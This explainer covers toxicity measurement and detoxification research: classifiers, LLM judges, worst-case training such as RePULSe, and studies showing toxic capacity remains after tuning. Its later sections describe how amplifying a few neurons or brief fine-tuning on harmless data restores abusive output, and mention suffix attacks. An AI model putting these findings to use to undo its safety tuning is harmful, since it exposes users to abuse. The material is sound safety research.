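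Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

After that date, no one can use Perspective to repeat the published measurements, score a new model, or follow Pozzobon and colleagues' recommendation to rescore old continuations. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers will need the old model or its saved text, and will have to score both methods' outputs with something else.

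Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores from between May and August 2026 for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Anyone can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for text that a model has yet to write. Someone could train a classifier on the archive to imitate Perspective, but it would probably inherit Perspective's errors.

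The alternatives have related problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and, according to its documentation, may score profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. In a test reported in *How AI Fails* (2025), toxic-bert, a related open model, gave an average toxicity score of 0.279 to 10,000 samples of African American English and 0.148 to 10,000 samples of standard English. Differences in content could explain part of that gap. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so its scores could drift too. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. This lets users define what counts as harmful, but the results depend on how they word the policy.

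General-purpose language models can also rate toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, then compared the averages with ratings by ten recent models. Across 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale, the models' average rating was typically within 0.16 points of the human average. Perspective's average was 0.82 points below the human one, and Detoxify's was 1.03 points below.

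This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted each classifier's probability to the 1-to-7 scale, but a probability doesn't measure severity. A classifier can be certain that a sentence is harmless or that it is mildly rude, and neither would give a rating in the middle of the scale. They also used machine-written sentences and left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters.

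The setup also matters. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral". No model was best in every setup. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%.

Language models also share some of the classifiers' biases. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English. The average gap in toxicity ratings was 0.091, much smaller than the 0.774 gap in how professional the texts seemed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that individual models judge fairly consistently but often disagree with one another, especially on questions that depend on culture. Ryu, Lee and colleagues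 (2026) found in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* that typos and informal spelling made models more likely to judge a neutral text as socially biased.

Using a fixed version of an open model as the scorer for a new tuning run at least keeps the reward from changing. If the scorer is a language model, Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing the full prompt. It is also worth scoring pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group they mention or the dialect they use before training, because bias is much easier to find then than in the finished model. If "my neighbour is a gay man" gets a reward 0.3 lower than "my neighbour is a tall man", the policy will learn that difference.

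## Toxic outputs that remain after training

A tuned model can have low average toxicity and still occasionally produce toxic text. In Lu and colleagues' test, PPO cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 4.4%. If every prompt were equally risky, about 0.18% of single continuations, or 1,800 per million, would still be toxic.

If further training reduced the rate of toxic continuations to one in a million, the chance of at least one among n continuations would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

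| Continuations | Chance of at least one toxic | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 1,000 |

If a tuned model produces one toxic continuation in a million, a test of a few thousand continuations would almost certainly miss it. The reward curve wouldn't reveal the problem either, because if toxic continuations score 5 points lower than the rest, they reduce the average reward by only 0.000005.

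Real prompts aren't equally risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, in which p₁ to pₙ are the risks of the individual prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If one prompt in 10,000 leads to abuse 1% of the time and the others never do, the average rate is one in a million. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every risky prompt, but a user who retries a risky prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing abuse. Jones and colleagues found that the highest risk in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, so developers can often extrapolate from a small test to use with up to 1,000 times as many prompts. This requires estimating each prompt's probability of a bad output, since a pass or fail result contains too little information.

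### Why ordinary training stalls

Reinforcement learning directly corrects only the text that the policy samples, so rare failures get few direct corrections. A run of 2 million continuations would include 20,000 toxic ones if the toxicity rate were 1%, but only about two if it were one in a million.

REINFORCE reduces toxic outputs more slowly as they become rarer. Suppose a policy has a single weight and chooses between one good and one bad continuation. When the bad one has a small probability p, the average step lowers p by a fraction proportional to p. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore takes ten times as many steps as going from 1% to 0.1%, and the next tenfold reduction takes ten times as many again. A real network reduces them faster because its weights affect many texts at once, so learning to avoid one insult also makes similar ones less likely.

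### Training on the worst samples

One remedy is to focus training on the worst continuations instead of the average. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, start PPO with full batches, then gradually limit updates to the lowest-scoring part of each batch. With GPT-2 and the most negative movie-review prompts, the average sentiment logit was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary PPO. With three runs of each method, that gap is only about two standard errors. On the hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the non-toxic score rose from 2.56 to 2.83, a smaller but statistically clearer gain.

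In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose how much weight to give to the worst outcomes. For comparison, they used the earlier method to train separate copies of Pythia 70M, a small open model. The table shows two of them, one trained on the worst 90% of samples, which is close to ordinary training, and the other on the worst 10%.

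| Measure | Trained on worst 90% | Trained on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, worst 80% of continuations | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% | 0.292 | 0.105 |
| Positive sentiment, worst 80% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Positive sentiment, worst 20% | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The two copies score almost the same on the broad measure of toxicity, but in the worst fifth the first is nearly three times as toxic. For sentiment, improving the worst case may lower the average, although the results varied too much between runs to be sure. The classifiers used as the reward also produced these scores. A separate language model used as a judge also rated the adjustable model's text as much safer than the untuned model's, but that test didn't include the copy trained on the worst 90%.

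This method helps with fairly common failures. It can't do much about a one-in-a-million output, because the worst 10% of a batch contains only text that the policy happened to sample.

### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues address this with RePULSe, which trains a second language model to write the bad text. Its goal is the target distribution

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) e^(−c r(x, y)),

where c sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. This is what the sign-flip bug produced by accident, except that the current policy π replaces the reference model. Suppose the policy writes an abusive continuation with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −3, and everything else has a reward of 2. At c = 2, the abusive continuation makes up 96% of the target. Keeping π in the formula concentrates the search on bad text that the policy might actually write.

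For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The second model, q, writes several continuations, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program weights each one by π(y|x) e^(−c r(x, y)) / q(y|x) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This corrects for the difference between q and the target.
3. An update moves q closer to the target. It uses the forward divergence KL(σ‖q), which penalises q for missing any kind of bad text that the target contains.
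4. The policy writes its own continuations, as in ordinary training.
5. The policy's weights move in the direction

(average over π of (R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)) − α (average over σ of ∇ log π(y|x)).

The first part is the usual REINFORCE update with a leave-one-out baseline. The second part, weighted by α, lowers the probability of the text that q generated. When α = 0, the update is ordinary reinforcement learning.

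The second part doesn't weaken as toxic text becomes rare. In the one-weight example, each step removes about the same fraction of the bad continuation's remaining probability, as long as q keeps producing it. If all continuations of a prompt score the same, σ equals π and the second part averages to zero.

Zhao and colleagues also briefly tried a target that included only texts scoring below a fixed threshold. It did worse, possibly because q learns nothing when none of its samples falls below the threshold.

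### Two tokens after "This man is a"

In their two-token experiment with DistilGPT2, Zhao and colleagues measure the remaining risk as the total probability of a word from their list of bad words. One pass through the model gives the probability that the first token is a listed word. For each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens, another pass gives the probability that the second token is a listed word. Multiplying each second-token probability by the probability of its first token, then adding the results to the probability from the first pass, gives the total without sampling error.

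PPO and leave-one-out soon stopped lowering the total, while RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended far below both. Average reward, estimated from 500 samples, was nearly the same for all the methods, so reward alone gave no reason to prefer RePULSe.

The word-list test is the clearest evidence for the method because the list is separate from the classifier that supplies the reward. But the list misses insults that use ordinary words, and the test covers only one prompt.

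### The tests with longer answers

The other two experiments used small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some written to provoke harmful answers. In these experiments, a bad output is any answer that scores below a threshold on the reward model.

| | SmolLM test | Llama test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
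| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both tests, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the average penalised reward and the share of bad outputs, but with SmolLM the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack by adding an automatically generated string of text to the prompt, although that test used only ten prompts.

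These tests can't measure rates as low as one in a million. Even a run with no bad outputs in 10,000 test answers would rule out only rates above about 0.03%. The high β in the Llama test also means that some bad text would remain even with perfect ordinary training. If one answer scores 12 points lower than another, the best policy at β = 2 reduces its probability relative to the better answer by a factor of only about 400.

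RePULSe needs samples from two models, so each step takes about twice as much computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. It still did better than the other methods because the policies had nearly stopped improving by then. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than the ordinary methods, which had twice as many updates. It may also have trouble with a model that already produces little harmful text, because q would have few harmful texts to learn from. In addition, q is trained to write harmful text, so leaking a more capable version would be dangerous.

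The most important limit is that the same reward model defines bad outputs in both training and testing. Nonsense and irrelevant answers also tend to score poorly, so Zhao and colleagues read samples and set the thresholds low enough that most answers below them were egregiously bad. But if harmful text gets a high score, q isn't trained to write it and the test doesn't count it. False alarms could also do more damage than in ordinary training. If a toxicity classifier gave very low scores to harmless mentions of gay people, q would learn to write them and the policy would learn to avoid them, even if they were already rare.

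### What training changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model to produce less toxic text affects its ability to produce such text. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes some words more likely to come next. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the internal state, then used it to find neurons whose vectors point in the direction it associates with toxicity. Many of these vectors make swear words or insults more likely.

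Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On the "challenging" prompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but small changes across many layers shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic directions without removing them. When they made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly, the score rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

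Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this explanation. They took four untuned models and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activity after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by making toxic neurons less active, this should have reproduced most of the reduction. The table shows average toxicity as measured by Detoxify.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
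|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 3% | 2% | 17% |

Most of the effect came from slight changes that DPO made to the activity of neurons throughout the network. A little over half of the neurons then contributed less to toxicity, while the rest contributed more. Copying the changes in all the neurons that contributed less reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons that had already shifted toward lower toxicity, and those neurons make up about half the network.

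The two results are compatible, because amplifying a toxic neuron can bring back abusive output even if suppressing that neuron accounted for only a small part of the original reduction. Yang and colleagues agree that the capacity for toxic text remains after training, and describe it as thinly masked.

### Whether the same holds for PPO

The evidence for PPO comes from a university course project, *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, which studied sentiment rather than toxicity. After PPO made GPT-2's reviews more positive, almost all the changed weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their old values, where 1 means the same direction. The model still contained the vectors that promoted words such as "useless" and "horrendous". Amplifying the most negative neurons tenfold cut the average sentiment score from 0.80 to 0.43, which undid about 70% of the gain from training.

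Some of the negative neurons became more active after PPO, which differs from Lee and colleagues' account and fits better with Yang and colleagues' picture of many small changes that partly cancel out. The project doesn't compare the result with amplifying randomly chosen neurons, so some of the fall could come from generally disrupting the model. The project also tried rewarding PPO for changing the negative vectors, but none of the settings tried removed them without damaging the text.

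No comparable study shows the same for PPO and toxicity. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) detoxified two small Pythia models with PPO, but they used the models' outputs to infer the reward and didn't examine how training had changed the neurons. PPO would probably give a similar result, because the KL penalty in both methods favours small changes to the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the changes in the weights are so small and widely spread.

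### How easily toxicity returns

If training leaves the capacity for toxic text in place, later training might accidentally bring the toxic text back. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested this on six small chat models whose developers had already reduced their toxicity. They used LoRA to train each model for one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts. The developer hasn't released the original versions of the two Phi models.

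| Model | Original | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, one short round of training on harmless data undid almost all of the developers' reduction in toxicity, and Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than it was originally. Llama 2 was the exception, but it had improved least in relative terms, so there was less improvement to undo. The scorer was the same RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as in Hugging Face's detoxification example, so the absolute rates depend on its narrow definition of toxicity.

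Toxicity was hard to predict in models that other people had tuned and shared online. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 produced toxic text 10% of the time, while a version of Gemma 2 made for a similar purpose did so 0.8% of the time.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a possible explanation, which is that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses much more data than later tuning. In its experiments, training against the earlier tuning quickly moved models back towards their original behaviour. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that had trained on more good examples did better at first but then deteriorated faster, and larger models also declined more steeply at first. Those experiments used deliberately bad examples, so they don't fully explain why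 harmless data has a similar effect.

Removing the weights responsible for harmful output may protect a model better than bypassing them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also trained models on Dolly, but measured harmful answers to dangerous requests instead of toxic language. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.300, compared with 0.036 for a copy that the researchers had pruned beforehand. Pruning lowered the score less for two Qwen models, by 59% with 14 billion parameters and 32% with 32 billion.

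None of these experiments started from a model that PPO had tuned against a toxicity classifier alone. To test that case directly, researchers could detoxify GPT-2 with PPO, train it further on harmless text, and measure its toxicity again, which would take little compute. Anyone who adapts a detoxified model to a new task should repeat that measurement anyway, even if the new training data contains nothing offensive.
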